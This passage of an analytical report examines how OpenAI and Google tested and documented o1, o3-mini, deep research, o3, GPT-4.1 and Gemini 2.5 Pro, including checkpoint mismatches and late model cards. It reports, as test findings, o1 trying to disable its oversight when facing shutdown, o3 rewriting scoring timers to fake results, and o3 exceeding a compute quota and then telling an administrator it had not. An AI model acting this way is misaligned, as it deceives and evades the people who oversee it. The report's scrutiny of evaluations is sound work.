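| Hacking puzzles, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (at least a bronze medal in machine learning competitions, in ten attempts) | 37% | 24% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 36% | 33–34% |

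The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways, by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time, but said he was not sure. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not used the release version. He wrote that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", and that the real o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. He said he didn't know why the company had not communicated this better.

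When asked why OpenAI did not revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more cards than before. He added that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. This is a fair account of the tests' purpose, but it makes the choice of checkpoint harder to defend, because a weaker model may pass a safety test that the released one would fail. By saying that the released o1 was better, Roon also admitted that OpenAI had tested a weaker model.

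### Mowshowitz's critique

*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a long critique by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, records these exchanges. He had drafted a review of the card before he realised that its data did not describe the released model. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which parts of the card reflected the full o1, and he had no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. The scope passage, which answers much of his question, came six days later.

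The passage shows that he overreached in some places. He believed the refusal and jailbreak tests had also used a different checkpoint, and he hoped the released o1 had reversed the decline on StrongReject, but those tests were run on the release checkpoint. On the harder of OpenAI's two main refusal tests, the released o1 scored 0.92, slightly below o1-preview's 0.934.

He also guessed that METR had tested the final o1, because METR's results were the strongest in the card. He could have seen that this was wrong, because the original PDF already described the model METR tested as an earlier checkpoint. He also complained that OpenAI had not found time to say that the card was out of date, but he overlooked the "near-final" remark, which was brief and easy to miss.

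OpenAI confirmed Mowshowitz's main charge, that none of the preparedness results behind its risk ratings came from the model it launched. The company apparently did not repeat those tests on the final o1, though Mowshowitz had assumed it must have. In the scope passage, OpenAI justified the ratings by saying the earlier results applied, and it cited no new ones.

His objection about o1 pro, a version of o1 that spends more computing power on each answer, also holds. He found no sign that OpenAI had tested it, and the scope passage lists no checkpoint or result under that name, though OpenAI describes the card as covering "the full family of o1 models". If o1 pro is the same model given longer to think, the tests of o1 are some evidence about it, but probably not enough. OpenAI lists longer runs among the things that could reveal abilities its tests missed, and extra thinking is a similar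 advantage.

### Why a small change can move a score

According to OpenAI, the near-final checkpoint and the later releases differed mainly in how well they followed formats and instructions. This improvement would be modest for a chatbot, but it matters much more in tests of hacking or autonomy, where the model works as an agent. Testers connect it to a program, usually called a scaffold, that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. If the model writes a command in the wrong format, the scaffold can't run it, even if the idea behind it was good.

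Small error rates add up over a long task. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the model had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts per puzzle. If a puzzle needs all 60 rounds and one malformed command ruins the attempt, a model that formats 95% of its commands correctly has about a 5% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of completing an attempt without an error. At 99%, the chance is 55%. Over 12 attempts, the chance of at least one error-free run rises from 43% to almost 100%. Real agents can often recover from a bad command, so the true effect is smaller, but a few points of reliability could still determine whether a model solves the puzzle or looks incapable.

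OpenAI's system card attributes o1's lower hacking scores "largely" to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI also listed instruction-following among the things that had improved by the release. If weaker instruction-following cut the near-final model's college-level score by up to half, the later improvement could plausibly have restored those points, and perhaps added more.

The joint tests by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had a similar weakness. NIST's announcement, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes the tested model as the one released on 5 December. But in the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) call it an early version without the full set of safeguards planned for the public release, and report that it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

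Their staff therefore spent part of a limited test window on repairs. They ran early versions of the tests on practice tasks, checked the results for technical faults, adjusted the prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full set, found remaining faults, made more repairs and ran it again.

After this work, o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, within ten attempts each. The same institute's figure for o1-preview was 35%, whereas OpenAI's hacking tests had ranked o1-preview above o1. The institute's result is what one would expect if formatting faults had been holding o1 back, but it does not prove that OpenAI underestimated the model, because the two sets of puzzles differ and the standard errors on the institute's figures are about eight points.

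o1 did less well in the British half of the tests, where it solved 79% of the easiest hacking tasks, those suited to a technical person without security training, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. The UK institute said it had too little time to find the limit of o1's abilities. Both institutes warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. They gave OpenAI their initial findings early enough to affect the launch, but offered no assurance about the model it was about to release.

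### METR's two-hour result

METR's part of the card is a good example of why OpenAI treats test scores as lower bounds. METR gave o1 a set of multi-step tasks on a virtual computer and compared its average score with the scores of people who had worked on the tasks under different time limits.

With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's suite. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having o1 produce six options at each step and choose among them. The score rose to about the level of people given two hours per task, above Claude's score with the simple scaffold. The model was the same in both runs, so the first run alone would have understated what o1 could do.

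METR thought the second result also understated o1's ability. It judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misuse of the tools rather than a lack of ability. It had no information on the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it was partly guessing how to interact with the model. o1 had also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

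If an agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, about 35 of them are spurious. A better scaffold that turned 12 of these into successes would raise the score from 50 to 62, and one that turned all of them into successes would raise it to 85. A score of 85 is very unlikely, because an agent that gets past a formatting error may still fail for a real reason later in the task. METR did not estimate where in that range o1 would end up, so o1's measured score is of little use as an upper limit on its ability.

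The "two hours" figure comes from comparing average scores across a whole suite, so it does not mean that o1 could reliably do any job that takes a person two hours. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (METR, March 2025) proposed a measure closer to that idea, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than o1, it was around 50 minutes. They connect progress on longer tasks with reliability, recovery from mistakes and tool use, which late post-training can improve.

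METR had the same difficulty with o1-preview. The model did not outperform the best public model in METR's tests, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities. To rule out an ability, testers would have to try everything that millions of users might try after the launch. Mowshowitz objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound, and that OpenAI had described its tests as a lower bound.

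Testers can narrow this gap with advantages that ordinary users lack. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI also tested a "pre-mitigation" model, which lacked the released model's safety training, and experts in biology and nuclear weapons worked with it. But the agent tests used an earlier checkpoint, which tended to widen the gap because it was worse at following instructions than the model users were about to get.

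Testing an earlier checkpoint also affects other conclusions in the card. Apollo Research found that o1 could scheme in basic ways. When Apollo gave the model a strong goal and led it to believe it faced shutdown, o1 tried to switch off its own oversight in 5% of cases. Apollo still thought a catastrophic outcome unlikely because o1's skills as an agent appeared insufficient, but said its tests were not designed to assess this directly. These were the skills that later changes to the model were most likely to improve.

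### The equivalence argument

OpenAI determined that its earlier "frontier testing results" applied to the released o1 because it had the same base model as the near-final checkpoint, meaning that both came from the same main training run. OpenAI described the changes since then as "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions.

The argument is strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, because better formatting does not add to a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology. Much of the evidence on weapons also came from the pre-mitigation model. In 34 scenarios about designing new chemical or biological threats, for example, outside experts rated that model's help "medium" in 22 and "low" in 12. Later formatting improvements to the released version would hardly have changed those ratings.

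The argument is much weaker for hacking and autonomy, because the changes were in the abilities that agent tests depend on most. OpenAI had been stricter in 2023, when it wrote that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's autonomy would require the Alignment Research Center to test the deployed version. The tested and deployed versions probably differed more then, but OpenAI did not say in the o1 card how large a difference would make earlier results no longer apply. Google later relied on an earlier model's tests in a similar way for Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models.

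The framework still left a wide margin. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy and "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only a rating of "high" after safeguards would have barred the launch. Better formatting would have had to raise o1's cybersecurity rating by two levels to reach that threshold. Even o1-preview, which scored nearly twice as high as the near-final model on the college-level hacking tests, was rated only "low". OpenAI's ratings were therefore probably right, but readers had to trust its claim that the late changes had little effect on the tests, because the company published nothing they could use to check it.

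OpenAI could easily have produced such evidence. The hacking puzzles, software tasks and machine learning competitions need no human participants, so it could have rerun them on the release checkpoint and published both sets of scores. Reusing earlier results is easier to justify for the tests with people, which would be impractical to repeat for every late change. Forty-six biology experts had compared the model's answers with those of other experts, and six more had worked with o1 over a week. OpenAI could have set a rule in advance for repeating these tests, for example if any automated score changed by more than a fixed amount.

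OpenAI already had some useful data from the o1-preview launch. In a note on the persuasion tests, it disclosed that it had also first evaluated o1-preview on a near-final checkpoint, and that the o1-preview results in the new card came from the final checkpoint. A table with both sets of results would have shown how much scores changed the last time OpenAI made late changes to a model. The note also means that the persuasion comparison was uneven, because o1-preview was finished and o1 was not.

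### o3-mini

OpenAI launched its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, 57 days after o1. The system card published that day (OpenAI, 2025) included a scope passage from the start. It again named a near-final checkpoint and a launched one with the same base model, but this time only the external red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. All other tests, including those for hacking, biology and autonomy, used the launched model.

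This met most of the criticism of the o1 card. OpenAI now made the equivalence argument only for tests that need people and take longer to repeat, writing that its risk recommendations "remain valid" for the release checkpoint. It didn't publish a side-by-side comparison of the two checkpoints, so this much narrower claim was still an assertion.

Because of its better coding and research engineering, o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach "medium" for autonomy, the area where a late gain in reliability can change a score most. It still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research, which a model would have to pass to be rated "high". Because OpenAI had tested the launched model, readers didn't have to wonder whether late post-training had changed that result, as they would have with o1.

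The red-teaming results could still mislead because they came from an older checkpoint. On 4 January, 27 days before the launch, a near-final version of o3-mini entered Gray Swan's public arena, where users try to break a model's safeguards. Their attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for o1. Post-training also affects refusals, so the rate for the launched model could have been higher or lower. OpenAI ran its own automated jailbreak tests on the launched version, which did about as well as o1-mini, the small model it followed.

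OpenAI also became more direct about the limits of its tests. It wrote in the o1 card that more prompting, further training or longer runs "could" bring out behaviour beyond what the testers saw, and in the o3-mini card that they "are likely to" do so.

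## February to April 2025: Deep research, o3 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI published o3-mini's system card on the day the model launched. Days later, in early February 2025, it released deep research to Pro plan subscribers without one. Deep research is an agent that searches the web in many steps, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI published the tool's card on 25 February, about three weeks after the launch.

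### Three weeks without a card

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company carried out "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before releasing deep research to Pro users, then ran more expert probing and automated tests before widening access. If that is right, OpenAI had results when it decided to launch and was only late in telling anyone else. The newsletter Transformer offers modest support for this account. It criticised OpenAI for the missing card but added that the company had supplied some information about its testing on request. OpenAI didn't date the individual tests, so readers can't separate the results it had at launch from those it added in the following three weeks.

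The delay mattered more than it would have for a weaker model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated deep research "medium" in all four areas of the framework, the highest rating that allowed a launch. No earlier OpenAI model had reached "medium" in cybersecurity. OpenAI also wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would earn a "high" rating.

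The evidence that deep research had not yet reached "high" in biology was mixed. Experts from Signature Science used a version without the final safety training to work through 31 scenarios about designing new biological threats. They saw a clear improvement over o1, but no attempt reached "high" or "critical". A second group of experts, who had made only limited use of the model, judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This offers limited reassurance, because the threshold concerned meaningful help, and a novice can get plenty of that without being fully enabled.

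For deep research, OpenAI tested the model it launched as well as the version without safety training, which avoided the main fault of the o1 card. But deep research raised a new question about which launch a test belongs to, because OpenAI had built it on an early version of o3, a reasoning model it did not launch under its own name until 16 April. Paying users therefore had a specialised form of o3 for about ten weeks before OpenAI published o3's system card.

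This gave OpenAI a head start on testing o3, which is a fair argument for a shorter test window in April. But the argument is incomplete because the model kept improving. With no web access and 12 attempts per puzzle, deep research solved 55% of the college-level hacking puzzles and 47% of the professional ones. The April version of o3 solved 68% and 59%.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April, five days before the o3 launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the testing time as six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. The Financial Times's sources also complained that testing was less thorough and had too few resources, and said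 OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

A person testing o3 called the pace "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relayed the same tester's claim that checks had been more thorough when the technology was less important. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) repeated a GPT-4 tester's warning that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The Financial Times also reported criticism that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints, as it had with o1.

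OpenAI didn't deny that the testing windows had shrunk. It said that automated tests saved time and that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

The claim that testing windows were short is well supported, because eight people agreed on it and OpenAI explained why they were short. The comparison with GPT-4 needs more care. OpenAI had already cut testing to a week for GPT-4o in May 2024, so the fall from months to days was not new. GPT-4's six months also included work on making the model safer, and its testers probably spent some of that time developing tests that teams in 2025 could reuse.

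The remark about the two months is harder to answer, because ready-made tests detect the abilities their designers thought of, and people who explore a model for weeks sometimes find others.

### What outside testers could conclude about o3

OpenAI launched o3 with a smaller model, o4-mini, and this time published the system card the same day. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the outside companies and nonprofits it invited had access to both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, the versions it intended to release. The card gives the length of access for only one of these organizations, METR.

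| Tester | Subject | Access | Published result for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Working without human help | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints, with a subset of OpenAI's own results | Completes half of the tasks that take a person about 90 minutes |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Early access, no dates | Schemes less than o1, but still deceives at times |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking | Early access, no dates | Solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium and none of 4 hard |
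| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological risks | Early access, no dates | None in the card |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards | Early access, no dates | None in the card |

The 15 days were more than METR had in February for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when it received an earlier checkpoint one week before the release. They were also more than the "just days" reported by the Financial Times, but both accounts can be true because the newspaper was describing several groups of testers. METR still labelled its o3 evaluation preliminary.

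METR found that in about 1% of all attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. The scores alone would not have shown this. In one task, the model had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by rewriting the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. METR counted successful cheating as failure.

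The cheating raised the worse possibility of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of it in o3's answers but warned that it might not show there, and that detecting it would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning. Apollo made a similar point about the deception it found. In one of its tests, o3 raised its own computing quota after being told not to, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit.

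METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. But it thought that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model, and that stronger ones might require testing during development. More days with the same access would not have removed that limit. METR published a fuller account of reward hacking in recent models on 5 June, 50 days after the launch.

Better access helped METR evaluate the next model, GPT-5, in the summer of 2025. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the model as unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, partly because of that review. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

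Outside testers can also get more time but less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, began working inside the company in November 2026. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

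### How long the tests take

Automation shortens much of the testing, as OpenAI argued. For hacking, OpenAI ran each model 16 times on each of more than 100 puzzles, and a company with enough computers can do most of those runs at once. But some tests have a minimum length because the model needs time to work. MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of machine learning skill, normally gives an agent 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions, and up to 100 hours in some experiments.

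Running all 75 side by side takes one day. But testers rarely get a good measurement the first time, and the US and UK institutes had to repair their o1 set-up and run it again. Three rounds, with no pause to study the results, would take three days at 24 hours each, or twelve and a half days at 100 hours each. The longer version would have used most of METR's 15 days on a single test, and it would not have fitted into the one-week window for GPT-4o.

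Odd results also take time to check, because someone has to read what the model did. Deep research solved 91% of the college-level hacking puzzles with web access and 55% without. OpenAI's staff read through the runs and found that the model had sometimes come across published solutions or hints. Counting single attempts, its success rate with web access fell from 56.8% to 39% once they removed the affected runs, which was within the margin of error of the rate without web access.

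In this case, a hurried team would have overestimated the model's hacking ability, which is the safer error. Sandbagging or a broken tool would lead to an underestimate, and a team can't know which error it has made until it checks.

Tests with people are the hardest to speed up, though a company can do some of the work in advance. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and used their median score of 42% as a baseline for both deep research and o3. But it can't run expert sessions with a new model in advance, or studies comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't.

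OpenAI wrote this difference into the framework it published on 15 April 2025, the day before the o3 launch. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". The Safety Advisory Group can also request "deep dives", which include slower work such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, if it needs more evidence. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group can conclude without further testing that the model has not reached "High". Outside testing takes place only if OpenAI decides that a launch needs it and the testing is "available and feasible".

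This is a sensible way to ration expert time if the group gets the scores early. If it asked for a laboratory study two days before a launch, the launch would have to be postponed. Members also need time to read the report, which includes any observations that might change the meaning of the scores, such as the contaminated hacking runs. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that the group had reviewed the results and found that no area reached the "High" threshold, but it did not disclose how many days the group had.

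Those days could have mattered more for o3 than for GPT-4o, because o3 was closer to a threshold, and one more round of elicitation is much more likely to move a model across a threshold it is already near. OpenAI repeated its February warning that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats, and added that it expected them to reach that point "in the near future". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as "High" in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices such help.

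OpenAI improved on the o1 procedure in one respect by running a final automated sweep on the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, in addition to testing intermediate checkpoints. This answers the complaint about checkpoints, but only for the automated tests. METR's findings, and those of any expert who worked with an early version, still depended on the claim that the later changes were small.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

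OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before o3, and published no system card for it because, the company said, GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this explanation alongside criticism of how the company used the word "frontier". Earlier that month, Google had said that it had not published a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was still "experimental".

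GPT-4.1 in effect launched about two weeks before its official date, under a codename. During the launch broadcast, an OpenAI employee let slip that the codename was Quasar. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a model of that name had been available for the past two weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and OpenRouter confirmed that it was the same one. People had therefore been trying out the model without knowing who had made it or how its maker had tested it.

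According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson who was asked about the company's policy cited the 2023 promise to focus on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The spokesperson also cited the new framework, which covers any launch with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

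The exemption is defensible under both. GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI had stronger systems. The company had rated deep research below "high" in every area in February and was about to report the same for o3, so GPT-4.1 was probably below that threshold too.

The 2023 wording is still a poor rule, because it measures a model against the whole industry. If a rival's best model scores 80 on a test of some dangerous capability and a company's own best scores 60, the company could launch a model that scores 79, far beyond anything it has tested before, and the promise would not require a report. The exemption also covers more launches as the number of strong rivals grows, because any one launch is then less likely to lead the field.

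The framework's definition is better because it is based on whether the model could be dangerous. The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, but it doesn't define "frontier model". In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's leadership appoints, decides whether a model is covered. OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments", which the framework doesn't define either. The company therefore decides both whether a model needs the tests and whether the public sees the results.

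The framework covers small updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained on the output of larger ones) only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain. This exemption is reasonable for a company that releases many similar models, but an unexpected gain is hard to notice without testing, and the o1 case had shown that late training can matter a lot for hacking and autonomy. The automated tests take the least work, so OpenAI could run them on every update and publish the scores on a single page. It may have run them on GPT-4.1, since the passages it cited explain only why the framework might not have required testing.

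OpenAI published the new framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1, so one of the two documents it relied on was not public at launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version had dropped an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, and CyberScoop quoted him asking OpenAI to be clearer about this. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and said on X that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

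Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued more broadly that OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. OpenAI's conduct gives her argument some support. It had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* even though it released that model only as a "research preview", but in April it told developers to move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

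Outsiders ran some of the missing tests. SplxAI, a company that tests the security of AI products, built a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules that it had previously used with GPT-4o. Over more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. GPT-4.1 did better with a new prompt based on OpenAI's instructions, but SplxAI's team took four to five hours to produce it.

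SplxAI sells such testing, and a chatbot going off topic is much less serious than one helping to make a biological weapon, so its findings don't show that OpenAI missed a dangerous capability. They are still evidence against assuming that a new version behaves like the old one. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI was presenting it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

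OpenAI published some safety scores a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, covering areas such as jailbreaks and instruction following. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts but only 0.23 on StrongReject, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. These scores measure how well the model resists misuse, but not how dangerous it would be if that resistance failed.

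By August 2025, OpenAI was covering even its smallest models in the same system card as its larger ones. The GPT-5 card lists a successor to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, and gives results for the smaller models in an appendix. GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, remained available to developers after that.

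## March to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

OpenAI defended the missing system card for GPT-4.1 by arguing that the model was not at the frontier. That defense would have been hard to make for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" when it launched the model on 25 March 2025. Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety. Google published its first safety results 22 days after the launch and its first results on dangerous capabilities 34 days after the launch.

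The newsletter Transformer called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that their models were close to helping people make biological weapons. By many accounts Gemini was better than those models, so Transformer asked whether it carried the same risk. Google did not answer publicly until late April.

### Five documents in 94 days

| Date in 2025 | Document | Days after launch | What it added on dangerous capabilities |
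|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | First model card | 22 | No results, but a promise of a report "coming soon" |
| 28 April | Expanded model card, 17 pages | 34 | First results, including for hacking |
| 9 May | Revised model card | 45 | Partial retests of a newer version |
| 17 June | Technical report | 84 | New scores and the first account of outside tests |
| 27 June | Updated model card | 94 | Latest edition on Google's list of cards |

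The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages by Fortune's count, and most of it covers training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Its safety results were five automated scores, each comparing the new model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules in text conversations was 3.6 percentage points lower. Such scores measure how often a model produces hate speech or advice on suicide, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Google listed dangerous capability evaluations among the tests it had run, but gave no results for them.

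TIME dates the expanded card to 28 April. On 6 May Google released a newer version of the model, "a couple of weeks early" according to Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), so that developers could have it sooner. On 9 May Google updated the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), to cover both versions. The updated card has results for every threshold in the company's safety framework.

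Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates general availability, when Google stopped calling the model a preview, to 17 June. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has the same date. The latest edition of the model card listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is dated 27 June.

Google gave no verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model had been public for weeks. OpenAI had taken slightly longer than Google to publish detailed results for GPT-4o, but it gave an overall rating on launch day.

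### The "experimental" label

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch why Google had not yet published a report on the model. As TIME later recounted, she said that Google had already run safety tests and that the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into production.

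This argument has some merit, but it fits a small trial better than one as large as Google's. A developer may learn things from a small trial that it can't learn in a laboratory, and a card for a model that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and had posted on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". In June, Google put the Gemini app's audience at 400 million. Many of them probably never selected 2.5 Pro, but they could have.

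Readers could also learn little about the model from its label. Google (2025) listed the March version as "Experimental" in its cloud documentation, while another page of that documentation listed a "preview" with the same date in its name. The April card was titled "Preview", but Google had run the benchmarks in it on the version labelled experimental. In May, Google explained in a footnote that the two names referred to the same model.

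Google didn't follow Doshi's rule either, since it published the first card 62 days before general availability. Under her rule, the public would have waited 84 days for a card. The criticism may have led Google to publish it earlier. The rule also doesn't require a card for a model that never leaves the experimental stage. This had already happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is missing from Google DeepMind's list of cards and, according to a footnote, was released "as an experimental model only".

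Google's promises to governments make no exception for experimental models. The White House commitments cover "public releases", and a model that anyone can use in an app is a public release. Nolan and Kahn add that Google also agreed in October 2023 to a G7 code of conduct that commits companies to reporting publicly on the capabilities and limits of advanced systems.

Google's best defence is that none of these promises sets a deadline, so the report wasn't strictly late. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported on 17 April that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". But one purpose of these reports is to let outsiders judge a model's risks while its release can still be questioned. By the time Google published its first results, the model had been available to anyone with a Gemini account for more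 than two weeks.

Google's other explanation was that it publishes a full safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model. In this case Google did more than its rule required, publishing dangerous capability results 50 days before the technical report and covering the 6 May version in a card within three days. One long report per family is sensible if shorter documents with test results come out at each launch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such document on 25 March.

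### Alert thresholds and the next model

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind had issued on 4 February, seven weeks before the launch. The framework covered four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; machine learning research; and deceptive behaviour by the model. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one.

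The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is supposed to cover the progress that models make between rounds of tests. Google doesn't publish the scores that set off its alerts, but suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability threshold is 100 points and Google expects models to gain at most 30 points between rounds. It would then put the alert threshold at 70. If a model scores 65, its successor should score no more than 95, so Google can release the successor before the next round. If a model scores 75, its successor might reach 105, so Google has to test again sooner.

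Google applied this reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. By the framework's logic, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing any dangerous capability tests on it.

The method depends on steady progress, and Google's account suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a large step. Google wrote in the June report that it ran its full set of tests because the model showed "marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. After an improvement that large, the earlier model's scores are a poor guide to what the new one can do. Google allows for this in principle, because it also tests when it sees or expects an exceptional jump in capability. It didn't say when it had recognised the jump in 2.5 Pro.

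### What the tests found

By June Google had published a finding for all seven thresholds:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, uplift | Significantly help an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties | Detailed, accurate answers, but no consistent help with the hardest steps | Not reached |
| Cyber, autonomy | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Solved 1 of 13 hard hacking puzzles | Not reached |
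| Cyber, uplift | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges on key skills | Not reached, but alert threshold reached |
| Machine learning research, autonomy | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Best runs scored 50% to 125% of the best human solutions | Not reached |
| Machine learning research, uplift | Greatly speed up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | No dedicated test | Likely not reached |
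| Deception, level 1 | Be stealthy and aware enough that it might undermine human control | Passed 2 of 5 stealth tests and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness | Not reached |
| Deception, level 2 | Do the same even while humans monitor its output | Same tests | Not reached |

Google needed two kinds of cyber test because its two cyber thresholds cover different dangers. The older kind is a set of puzzles in which the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model that fails the hard puzzles probably can't run a whole attack alone, but it might still save a human hacker a lot of time on parts of an attack that the puzzles leave out.

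To test for the uplift threshold, Google built a benchmark of 48 challenges in four skills: reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Google rated the hard challenges as suitable for an experienced cybersecurity professional.

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 6 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
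| 6 May | 5 | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| June report | 7 | 14 | 6 | 27 |

The March version had already reached the alert threshold. Google wrote that revisions over the next few months could lead to a model that reached the critical capability level itself.

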